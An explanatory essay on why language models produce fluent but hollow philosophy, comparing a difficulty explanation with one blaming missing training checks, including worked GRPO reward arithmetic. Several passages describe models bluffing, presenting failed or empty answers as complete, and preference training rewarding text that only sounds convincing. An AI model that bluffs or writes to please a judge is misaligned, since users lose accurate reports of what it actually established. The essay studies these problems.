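# Difficulty as an explanation for hollow philosophical output from language models

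## What hollow output is and how it might be explained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent philosophy, but readers who know the subject often complain that it sounds deep and says little. One explanation is that training gives a model no way to check a philosophical answer. A competing explanation is that philosophy questions are harder than the mathematics questions people compare them with, and that models write empty text when a question is too hard for them.

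A puzzle about "is" and "ought" illustrates the complaint. Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never entail a moral conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a mock refutation of this view: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look factual and the conclusion follows from them, so the puzzle is to find the mistake.

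One reply in the dataset is that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, to grade this reply, it gave 0.9 out of 1 for strength because the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content". But reporting a belief is not the same as asserting it. Someone who writes that Tom thinks the earth is flat has made no claim about its shape. The word "smuggles" makes the model's answer sound like a diagnosis, but the answer gives no actual reason.

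A better reply focuses on the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, and this is a moral claim. A philosopher could still disagree, but would have something specific to dispute, because the reply identifies a premise, explains how it must be read and draws a consequence from that reading. Opus 4's "smuggling" answer contains no such step. Three expert raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and gave the better reply 0.95, 1 and 1.

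Hollow output is text that has the form of an insight or argument but contains no claim or step that survives careful reading. It overlaps with error, but a reader can correct an ordinary error, such as a wrong date, and keep the rest of the text, whereas correcting a hollow text leaves nothing to keep. Hollowness is different from vagueness too. The raters also scored each reply for clarity, centrality (whether it attacks something that matters to the argument) and "dead weight" (irrelevant material). The reply that Opus 4 admired was worthless, but it was short, and the raters gave it full marks for clarity and centrality and found no dead weight.

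Style is also a poor guide to the quality of an argument. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, describes submissions that read better because of AI but whose underlying arguments fall short. A clumsily written paper can also contain a sound argument.

The best-known account of a related fault is by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose *On Bullshit* (2005) argues that the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things really are. A liar has to think he knows the truth in order to steer his audience away from it, while a bullshitter ignores it and says whatever suits his purpose, which may turn out to be true. Frankfurt therefore places bullshit closer to bluffing than to lying, and compares it to a good counterfeit, which is faulty because of how it was made.

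This definition depends on the writer's state of mind, whereas hollow output is a property of the text. Sincere students sometimes write empty essays, and a cynical speechwriter can hit on a good argument. For language models the textual definition is easier to use, because a reader can apply it without first deciding whether a model could care about truth. Some writers have applied Frankfurt's term to language models anyway. *The Polite Liar* (2025) cites several who describe AI text as speech indifferent to truth, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) sorts such text into empty rhetoric, paltering (misleading by means of true statements), weasel words and unverified claims. Only empty rhetoric comes close to hollow output, since paltering, for example, can be quite informative.

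Bluffing means presenting a failed or incomplete answer as finished, whether or not the model internally represents it as failed. A long proof with one fatal gap is a bluff if the model presents it as complete, even if most of its lines are sound and worth keeping. The honest alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying plainly that an answer is partial.

Readers often fail to notice that a text is empty, and the standard evidence for this predates chatbots. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, took ten sentences from two websites that string buzzwords together at random in correct grammar, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". On their account, much of the apparent meaning comes from the grammar, because a well-formed sentence suggests that somebody meant something by it. The same words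 in scrambled order would be plain nonsense. About 280 undergraduates rated the sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The mean was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and more than a quarter of the students averaged above 3.

In a later study in the series, with 114 online participants, pseudo-profound statements averaged 2.72, motivational quotations with a discernible meaning ("A wet person does not fear the rain") averaged 3.05, and mundane remarks, such as that newborn babies need constant attention, averaged 1.44. In a final study, the empty statements averaged 2.29 and the quotations 3.13. So people tell the two apart on average, but in the first comparison the empty statements scored much closer to the quotations than to the mundane remarks. The participants were lay readers judging single sentences, and a philosopher reading a ten-page argument has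 far more material to judge. Still, an impression of depth is weak evidence of content, which matters a lot if training rewards impressions.

### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. A neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text and code, often trillions of words. Given "To be or not to", it should assign a high probability to "be". After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to reduce the error. The resulting network can continue almost any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. The training text presumably includes both good and bad philosophy, and the prediction task rewards a faithful continuation of either.

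Further training turns this into a usable product. Developers first train the model on curated examples of requests and good responses. They then use preference training, which rewards answers that human or AI judges prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward.

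Newer "reasoning" models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when an automatic check accepts its answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLVR as very similar to RLHF, except that the model of human preferences becomes optional. RLVR requires checkable questions, meaning questions whose answers an accepted procedure can grade right or wrong. Examples include a sum with an answer key and a theorem stated in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

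Most philosophy doesn't meet this requirement. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no accessible correct answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. The same subject can contain both checkable and conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, researchers can check whether a given set of axioms is consistent, but what properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

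### Strong in mathematics, weak in philosophy

Language models can clearly solve hard problems in mathematics. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group, an algebraic object whose existence had been among the most important open questions in group theory. Another concerned colouring the lines between every pair of points in a set. OpenAI's proof showed that the number of points needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. Gowers, a mathematician, had not necessarily expected to see this problem settled in his lifetime.

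The evidence of hollow output in philosophy is mostly testimony. The philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) found models abstract and imprecise, and some noticed that when a model was challenged on a weak point, it would produce a convincing-looking correction that didn't address the problem. Those models are long out of date, but the complaint persists. In Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes systems that can produce a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper in one go. One measurement points the same way. When Cooper and colleagues had models grade philosophical critiques, the more capable models agreed better with the experts, but letting a model reason at length before grading typically did not help.

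"Weak" needs qualifying. In August 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Simon Goldstein compares his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor. He supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so the article is little evidence of what Claude would have managed alone. The journal barred AI-authored work later that month, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, now under way, is a cleaner test. It requires primarily AI-generated essays, each with a report on how the entrant produced it, and its judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Results are due at the end of January 2027. For now the gap looks real, but its size is unknown.

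### Three explanations

Perhaps models lack understanding, and have learned how philosophy sounds without learning what it is about. A student research post by Finn Thomas for the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI) offers some support. Thomas fed 600 profound, pseudo-profound and mundane statements into Meta's Llama-3 and examined the model's internal representations. A classifier could tell the categories apart with 98% accuracy, but they differed mainly in how abstract the vocabulary was, and on that dimension the profound and pseudo-profound statements were close together. However, a system that only matched surface patterns should also fail at new mathematics, and models now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. A lack of understanding peculiar to philosophy would fit the facts, but that restriction would itself need explaining.

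On the training-signal view, philosophical output is hollow because training could not reward correct philosophy. The essay *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* credits RLVR with the recent gains in mathematics and code. It argues that developers cannot simply add philosophy to this training because there are few easy ways to grade it, and that the result is prose whose sentences "sound right but say little". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, has made the more general point that progress is fastest where answers are easy to check, as The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports.

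According to the difficulty view, language models write hollow philosophy because philosophy questions are harder, and a model would also write hollow mathematics if the problems were equally hard. This explanation doesn't require anything special about training. Frankfurt similarly wrote that bullshit is unavoidable when people have to speak about matters beyond their knowledge, and a chatbot that answers nearly every question is often in that position.

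### Why the obvious comparison fails

A confound is a factor that varies along with the one under study, so either might explain the result. Pennycook and colleagues may have encountered one when they tested whether careful reasoners are better at telling real quotations from pseudo-profound sentences. In their last study, the correlation was only 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. But half of the source material for the pseudo-profound sentences was the vocabulary of the wellness author Deepak Chopra, and many participants knew of him. Among participants who didn't, the correlation was 0.19 and statistically significant. Familiarity with Chopra's style may have let some people spot the fakes without any reasoning.

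Comparing mathematics with philosophy has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose someone compares a model's answers to calculus exercises with its essays on free will. The exercises are easy and checkable, while the question of free will is hard and uncheckable. The training-signal view and the difficulty view both predict sound answers and hollow essays, so that result wouldn't favor either view. Collecting a thousand more exercises and essays would only measure the same gap more precisely.

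The two factors may have a common origin. *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines philosophy roughly as the problems left over once every problem with a known formal method has moved into a field of its own. If that is right, the same sorting left philosophy without an answer key and with the problems that nobody had been able to solve. But the definition fits the great open questions better than it fits a philosopher's daily work. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, an objection about infinite amounts of happiness has almost no force against someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases, and a reader can see that in a minute without an answer key.

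In its simplest form, the difficulty view predicts that a model will do sound work on easy philosophy of this kind and hollow work on mathematics hard enough to defeat it, while the training-signal view predicts the reverse. The Aunt Dahlia puzzle seems to count against the difficulty view, since the raters agreed almost perfectly and Opus 4 still got it wrong, but it is a single case and one of that model's largest mistakes on the whole dataset. Also, what is easy for people can be hard for a model. In The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, for example, a software engineer tells several chatbots that he needs to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advise him to walk.

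## The case that philosophy is simply harder

Written out as an argument, the difficulty view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a question exceeds a model's ability and the model answers anyway, its answer tends to be hollow.
2. Philosophy questions exceed models' abilities more often than the mathematics questions people compare them with.
3. So models will produce hollow text more often in philosophy, even if neither the subject nor the training has any special effect there.

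Difficulty alone could produce a large gap between subjects, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model writes hollow text on 80% of the questions that exceed its ability and on 5% of the others, whatever the subject. If 10% of mathematics questions are beyond it, about one in eight of its mathematical answers will be hollow. If 60% of philosophy questions are beyond it, half of its philosophical answers will be hollow. That is a fourfold gap, even though the two rates are the same in both subjects. Someone who holds the training-signal view would say that the rates themselves differ between mathematics and philosophy, and overall averages can't show who is right.

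A defender of the difficulty view has to explain why failure produces hollow text and not plain mistakes, like the wrong number a model gives when it gets a sum wrong. The defender can answer that pretraining teaches models what arguments look like in every subject. A model that can't find the decisive step can still write the setup, the terminology and the confident conclusion, which make up most of an essay. This answer assumes that the model writes something when it could abstain. Training may well encourage that habit, but if it does so equally in both subjects, the difference between them still comes from difficulty.

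### What "harder" could mean

The argument depends on what makes a question hard. One measure is expert time, or how long a competent person needs. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers by hand takes hours, though children learn the method at school. Another measure is the expert failure rate. Many specialists get some probability puzzles wrong, even though the puzzles take only a minute to read. A third is the length of the search, or how many ideas, objections and dead ends someone has to go through before reaching an answer. The search can be very long even if the answer fits on a page. A question can also be hard because nobody agrees on how to settle it. Finally, model-relative difficulty is how often a given model fails.

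A question can be hard by one of these measures and easy by another. Philosophy has no single level of difficulty when measured by expert time, since the Aunt Dahlia puzzle takes a few minutes and philosophers have argued about free will for more than two thousand years. The expert failure rate is hard to apply to conceptual questions because there is no answer key to show who failed. But if specialists split evenly between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum failure rate.

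Model-relative difficulty makes the explanation nearly circular, although it seems to suit an argument about questions that exceed a model's ability. If a question counts as hard because the model fails on it, and writing hollow text is one way of failing, then "the model writes hollow philosophy because philosophy is hard for it" means little more than that the model does badly because it does badly. No result could refute this explanation, since every hollow answer would count as proof that the question was hard.

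This measure also doesn't separate a subject's difficulty from the effect of training. Suppose developers somehow rewarded a model for millions of correct philosophical answers and never trained it on mathematics. The model would presumably fail more often at mathematics, so the measure would rank mathematics as harder. A defender could then cite difficulty to explain the failures, even though the developers' choices had caused the whole difference.

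We can avoid circularity by estimating difficulty from people's performance before looking at what the model wrote. A question's intrinsic difficulty is how hard it is apart from any particular model's training, and we can estimate it from how long experts take and how often they succeed. The difficulty view is then a falsifiable claim that questions that are hard for people also tend to defeat models, and that this is why philosophical output is hollow. The link only has to hold on average, since models also fail some easy questions, as when chatbots advised a man to walk to the car repair shop.

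Lack of an agreed method raises a different problem. If nobody agrees on how to settle a question, nobody can write an automatic grader for it, which is the problem the training-signal view describes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, calls unverifiable answers the biggest part of the challenge of getting AI to do good philosophy. Someone who counts unverifiability as a kind of difficulty can explain hollow philosophy by difficulty, but that explanation is then the same as the training-signal view. To keep the two views apart, "difficulty" has to mean something like expert time, expert failure or length of search.

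### Wei Dai on philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued that a good long-term future depends on answering many philosophical questions that people find hard. He initially saw three ways for AI to go well. People could solve the important problems first and program in the answers. They could solve metaphilosophy, that is, understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans. Others added a pause in technological progress, during which humanity reflects for thousands or millions of years, and AI that stays under the control of users who care about getting philosophy right. Dai thought something would probably go wrong on any of these routes.

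This argument about the risks of AI starts from the difficulty of philosophy. Dai's evidence for that difficulty is largely a record of failed attempts. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post, he recounts working on anthropic reasoning (how to reason from facts about one's own existence), then decision theory, then metaphilosophy. He and others made some progress on the first two but did not find full solutions, and he was not getting far alone on metaphilosophy.

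When a commenter called Shmi challenged the 2019 post, Dai asked whether repeated failure to find an easy approach isn't useful evidence that a problem is "intrinsically difficult". Shmi accepted it as an indicator but wasn't sure what the phrase meant. Special relativity needed a new way of thinking but only simple mathematics, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem needed both new thinking and a lot of calculation. Both were hard, but a model could be good at one kind of problem and poor at the other.

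Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, published the same day, suggests why philosophy might be hard. Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. In his view, it may work on any problem, but it is painfully slow. In mathematics a proof ends the debate, and Dai compares this to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds of argument and counterargument that settles every question. He also compares philosophy to a hypothetical computer that can keep revising its output. Such a computer solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether it will revise its current answer again.

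These comparisons describe a long search, which is the kind of difficulty the argument needs. But they also describe a search in which nobody can tell when they have finished, which is a lack of checks. Dai's account of why philosophy is hard therefore supports both explanations.

In the same post, Dai explains why machine learning in particular might struggle with philosophy. He divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state that changes how the thinker does both. A model might learn to evaluate arguments, but learning to propose them would be harder because there is little training data, and outsiders cannot observe the hidden state. The lack of data is probably a weaker objection now than in 2019, because developers now pretrain models on so much text. Dai's point about the hidden state has held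 up better, since published articles seldom record which drafts their authors abandoned or why.

In 2023 Dai raised the possibility that philosophy is simply hard for machine learning in general. He cited this three-part account but said he wasn't sure how strong it was. He also worried that people often fail to recognise good philosophy, and that a model might learn good philosophy in pretraining only for preference training to replace it with arguments that look good to users. That last worry is a version of the training-signal view, so Dai can't be cited as supporting only the difficulty view.

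Dai has also argued that philosophers themselves underestimate how hard their subject is. His evidence is that they are confident in new solutions to age-old questions, rarely attack their own ideas in earnest, and take little interest in metaphilosophy. Academic philosophers have replied that most of their colleagues take the difficulty seriously and that the confident tone of articles is a convention. They also gave examples of philosophers who changed their minds, including Hilary Putnam, who was famous for it, and Wesley Salmon, who gave up an influential theory of causal explanation because of counterexamples. If Dai is right, philosophers who are asked how hard a question is will give estimates that are too low, and researchers would do better to measure how long philosophers take to answer it or how often they disagree.

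Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, came closest to stating the difficulty view in the discussion under Dai's post. He wrote that humans are good at technological progress and bad at philosophical progress, and that he expected AI to be similar. If anything, he expected the gap to shrink, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there might be more room to improve in philosophy. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. If they are right, a model's strengths and weaknesses roughly follow those of people, whatever its developers reward.

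### The record of human philosophers

If philosophy is harder than mathematics, people should have struggled with it more, and by most accounts they have. David Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) that philosophers have converged on the truth about the big questions in their field far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have. The big questions in philosophy include how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god and what the basic principles of morality are.

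Part of his evidence is the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 931 professional philosophers answered thirty questions. Only one view, that there is an external world and people can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 of the questions, the leading view had less than 60%. In ethics, 26% favoured deontology (morality rests on duties), 24% consequentialism (only outcomes matter) and 18% virtue ethics (character comes first). If at most one of these theories is right, at least 42% of the respondents chose a wrong one.

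The 2020 survey was larger, with 1,785 respondents and a hundred questions, and the pattern was much the same. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 52% thought the mind is physical and 32% thought it isn't, while 62% accepted objective moral truths and 26% rejected them. Among people who answered both surveys, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points in eleven years. Bourget and Chalmers take this to confirm that philosophers don't often change their minds. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure is a net one and would show no change if ten people moved from one view to another and ten moved back.

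Chalmers also compares two lists of problems. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert published 23 problems for the coming century. By Chalmers' count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close. Counting how many of the big questions of the past people have since settled is a fairer test than surveying current opinion, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big at any given time.

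Chalmers thinks the immediate cause of persistent disagreement in philosophy is that opponents of an argument can nearly always deny a premise without giving up much. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to reject, whereas a mathematician can't plausibly reject an axiom that everyone else accepts. Arguments in philosophy therefore lead to more sophisticated disagreement. Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations, among them that some questions have no objective answer, that the disputants use words differently and that evolution didn't equip people for philosophy. He thinks all seven may be partly right but don't fully explain the disagreement, even together.

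He also asks whether philosophical questions are hard in themselves or only hard for humans, and finds the second somewhat more plausible. If the obstacle lies in human psychology, a language model might not share it, or might have picked it up from human writing.

Colin McGinn makes the strongest claim about human limits. In *Philosophical Provocations* he argues that human minds are probably not equipped to solve the "hard problem" of consciousness, roughly why physical processes come with experience at all. Peter van Inwagen has a statistical argument for a similar conclusion. Humans are probably not far above the level of intelligence needed to answer the big questions, or they would have made more progress. It would be a coincidence if they were exactly at that level, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that humans seem to be only just clever enough for a vast range of problems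 in mathematics and science, so the coincidence may not be so unlikely. Models' recent proofs in mathematics also suggest that they need not share the limits of human minds.

All this evidence concerns the difficulty of settling big questions, but a text can leave a question unsettled without being hollow. McGinn thinks nobody will solve the hard problem, yet he has written books about it that other philosophers find worth arguing with. Chalmers similarly holds that an argument can fail to move committed opponents and still give an undecided reader a good reason to accept its conclusion. The difficulty view can explain hollow text only if making even a single good move in philosophy is hard, and surveys of disagreement don't measure how hard that is.

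### Is philosophy really exceptional?

Daniel Stoljar denies that philosophy's record is so bad. On OUPblog, he argues that the topics of philosophy, such as mind and body, last for centuries while the questions philosophers ask about them change. Philosophers disagree about their current questions, but so do researchers in every field, and he thinks philosophers have solved many of their earlier ones.

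One of his examples comes from W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 asked in effect how words can have meaning if behaviour must determine what they mean and yet doesn't. The consensus now is that behaviour alone doesn't have to determine meaning, which removes the puzzle. Around the same time, philosophers of history asked how one historical event can cause another if causes require strict laws and history has none. Donald Davidson and others resolved that question by developing accounts that tie causation less closely to laws.

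If Stoljar is right, philosophy's frontier looks disordered for the same reason as any other field's, and most of the evidence that philosophy is exceptionally difficult disappears. But two examples can't establish that, and in both, philosophers removed a puzzle by rejecting one of its assumptions. Chalmers grants that philosophers are good at ruling views out, but says this doesn't amount to answering the big questions. Even the negative results are less secure than they seem. Chalmers's standard example of a settled point is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, but 24% of respondents to the 2020 survey still accepted or leaned towards that definition. *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a direct reply to Stoljar, argues that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

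Philosophers themselves disagree about how much progress their field has made. In the 2020 survey, 42% said a lot, 47% a little and 4% none. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) accepts that there is no convergence on the big questions, but looks for progress in small research communities rather than in the profession as a whole. By that standard, many big questions may in a sense already have answers. If so, how hard philosophy is depends heavily on which questions someone picks and whose agreement counts.

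A more radical reply is that philosophy needs no special ability. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, applies the Oxford philosopher's views to AI. Williamson regards philosophy as one more science, no more different from the others than they are from each other. In his view, thousands of researchers advance it in small steps, with methods that overlap heavily with those of other fields. The post concludes that if developers can build AI that automates the natural and formal sciences, they can do the same for philosophy, although its author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. One commenter objected that logic and set theory give at least an imperfect formal model of mathematics, and that nothing remotely similar exists for philosophy.

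On Williamson's view, philosophy and mathematics use the same abilities, so hollow philosophy needs no special cause and should mean that philosophical questions demand more of those abilities. But models now have a great deal of mathematical ability, so a defender of the difficulty view who accepts this picture has to say that ordinary philosophical questions demand more than research mathematics does. That is hard to believe of a puzzle like Aunt Dahlia's. The defender could instead say that philosophy draws on abilities that mathematics doesn't test. This would preserve the premise that philosophy exceeds models' abilities more often, but "harder" would no longer mean demanding more of the same abilities. The defender could then fairly be asked why models lack these other abilities, and might answer that nobody could train them into models.

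### What the difficulty view predicts

The difficulty view predicts that a model given a mathematics problem beyond its ability will produce the counterpart of Opus 4's "smuggling" answer, with definitions, lemmas and a confident conclusion but the decisive step missing or merely asserted. RLVR shouldn't prevent this, because on this view the cause is the gap between the problem's difficulty and the model's ability. Testing the prediction requires problems that the particular model under study can't solve, and these will become harder to find as models improve.

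A wrong proof isn't enough to confirm the prediction. If a model's failed proofs mostly contain a substantial argument with one bad lemma, or if the model mostly reports that it is stuck, then problems beyond its ability don't generally lead to hollow text. Hollow philosophy would then need another explanation, however hard philosophy is.

If philosophy is simply harder, a model should do easy philosophy well, even though no answer key taught it how. Suitable test tasks might include finding a word that changes its meaning halfway through an argument, or noticing that an objection attacks a claim nobody made. People would have to classify the tasks as easy before the model attempted them, or the reasoning would be circular. A few failures like the one on Aunt Dahlia wouldn't refute the view. But if a model wrote hollow answers to easy philosophy much more often than to mathematics that experts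 solve just as quickly and reliably, difficulty could not be the whole explanation.

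## The case that missing checks in training are to blame

According to the training-signal view, a model learns in pretraining what philosophical writing looks like, but no later stage of training reliably separates good arguments from those that only sound convincing.

Dai gave a version of this argument in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, a post from January 2024. Image generators were then notorious for drawing hands with four or six fingers, and Dai thought philosophy might go wrong for similar reasons. In both cases, good examples were scarce in the training data. But anyone can spot a bad hand, and developers can photograph more hands if they need to, whereas good philosophy is slow to produce and a system's progress at it is hard to judge. Dai later noted that AI-generated hands had become much better, as one would expect of a problem with quick feedback.

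A commenter asked whether good philosophical examples exist but are hard to collect, or whether nobody can say what would count as one. Dai thought either was possible. If nobody can say, collecting more text won't help. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* leans toward this second possibility. It says the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of a working definition of it that would let people judge whether an attempt had succeeded.

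### One step of RLVR, with numbers

A common method for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same problem. A program compares each final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. GRPO then works out an "advantage" for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of the group. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the formula:

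advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the two correct attempts more likely and the other six less likely.

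A correct attempt counts for more when correct attempts are rare. If one attempt in eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, and if seven were correct, each would get only 0.38. Beliaev (2026) notes in *Max Out GRPO Signal* that the advantage of a correct attempt scales as √((1−p)/p), where p is the share of attempts that are correct.

Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so no attempt did better than the others. The standard deviation is also 0, which leaves the formula undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting every advantage to zero. The attempts took computing time, but the model learned nothing from their rewards. Eight correct attempts have the same effect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 problems that a small model had either solved in all of 512 attempts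 or failed in all of them. The reward signal vanished, and the updates were driven mostly by a separate term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

Beliaev calls the problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight attempts at that problem will contain no success. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse when more of their training problems had no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. The wasted problems may not have caused the poor performance, since a weak model would fail more problems anyway. Some developers discard groups with no success. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps a group only if it contains both a correct and an incorrect attempt.

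A checkable question that is far too hard teaches a model as little as a question nobody can check. If a model writes hollow proofs of theorems it has no chance of proving, the cause could therefore be the difficulty of the theorems or the fact that such problems never gave the model a useful reward in training.

The two kinds of question still differ in whether a model can ever learn from them. A model that practises on easier problems may start to solve a hard one occasionally, and can then learn from it too. Beliaev speeds this up by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution. He adjusts the length of this hint so that the model succeeds about half the time, and removes it by the end of training. With the same amount of computing, a very small model trained this way was more than twice as accurate on hard mathematics as one trained with ordinary GRPO. A developer could also give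 a model the first half of a good essay on free will, but would still have no answer key to check the second half against.

### What preference training rewards instead

Preference training can produce a signal on any question, because a judge can nearly always prefer one answer to another. But the judge may prefer fluent answers to sound ones.

Suppose a model writes eight essays on free will, and a model of human preferences scores two of them 0.62 because they read slightly better, and the other six 0.60. GRPO works with any numerical reward, so the same formula applies. The mean is 0.605 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, which gives the two smoother essays an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as in the mathematics example. Dividing by the standard deviation has made a tiny difference in style push the model as strongly as the difference between right and wrong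 answers. Beliaev doesn't divide by it. Without that step, the advantages would be only 0.015 and −0.005, but they would still favor the smoother essays.

*CoRPO* (2025) also points out that GRPO measures each attempt against the others in its group, not against an absolute standard. With rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, this can never favor a wrong answer over a correct one. But if all eight essays are hollow, the ones the judge scores highest still get a positive advantage, and the model learns to write more like them.

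*Euston* (2026) shows how a checkable question keeps a model from being rewarded for flattering a judge. The project trained a model to say whether mathematical statements were true or false. The reward depended only on the final "True" or "False", and no judge read the rest of the text. The researchers accepted that they were giving up the finer distinctions a judge could make. Such a reward would miss nearly everything of value in most philosophical writing.

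The harm preference training does therefore depends on who the judges are. Pennycook's undergraduates would probably make worse judges than the experts who rated the Aunt Dahlia replies. Training on experts' careful judgments might reward real arguments, although those judgments are expensive and experts disagree. If the training-signal view is right, we should also expect hollow text in other subjects where judges can't easily check an answer. One commenter on Dai's post pointed out that training on human ratings could just as easily produce economic policies that look good but are bad.

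### Right answers and unchecked reasoning

Even in mathematics, RLVR often checks only the final answer. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. The method is nonsense but the answer is correct, so the attempt earns the full reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore makes the bogus step more likely along with the correct answer. If a derivation is flawless until a slip in the last line, every token in it gets a negative advantage.

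These errors partly cancel out over many problems. Crossing out digits usually gives a wrong answer, so a model that relies on it will be penalized more often than rewarded. Bad reasoning survives best where it often leads to the right answer by luck. True-or-false questions are especially risky because a guess has an even chance of being right. Beliaev removed questions with only two possible answers from his training data.

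Developers can also check the reasoning itself, for example by rewarding individual steps (process supervision) or by using Lean to check formal proofs. But a developer who checks only final answers against an answer key can't directly reward a sound proof over an unsound one that reaches the same result. This may contribute to the confident false proofs that models sometimes write.

The same gap is much more serious in philosophy, where readers usually care more about the argument than the conclusion. If someone proved that free will is compatible with determinism, and developers added this to an answer key, training against that key would reward every essay that reached this conclusion, however empty its argument. So teaching a model good philosophy would require checking the steps of the argument as well as the conclusion.

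### Could RLVR make philosophy worse?

So far the complaint has been that training fails to improve models' philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate checkpoint* suggests that heavy RLVR may also damage open-ended thinking. A checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from before most of the RLVR might therefore do better philosophy than the finished model.

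RLVR could do this damage in three ways. It might narrow the range of ideas a model comes up with. It might teach the model to stop admitting uncertainty, since "I don't know" usually earns the same zero as a wrong answer. And it might make the writing more formulaic and harder for people to follow. According to the essay, this last effect is less important because a formulaic text can still contain sound reasoning.

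There is some evidence that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve. According to the essay, models trained with RLVR do better than their pretrained versions when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained versions solve more problems when each gets many attempts. This would make sense if RLVR concentrates a model on solutions it could already find. But the finding comes from particular open models and benchmarks, and other groups report that longer, better-controlled training expands what a model can solve. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary: Shrinkage, Expansion, or Both?* (2025) addresses this dispute.

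Fewer solutions in mathematics do not necessarily mean fewer ideas in philosophy. Most measurements of diversity count differences in wording, and a model can express one idea in many ways. Diversity also falls at other stages of training, including preference training, so RLVR may not be the main cause. Some of the loss is welcome, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops producing bad answers. According to the essay, people can recover some variety by sampling many answers or asking for several at once, which suggests that training made certain outputs less likely without removing them.

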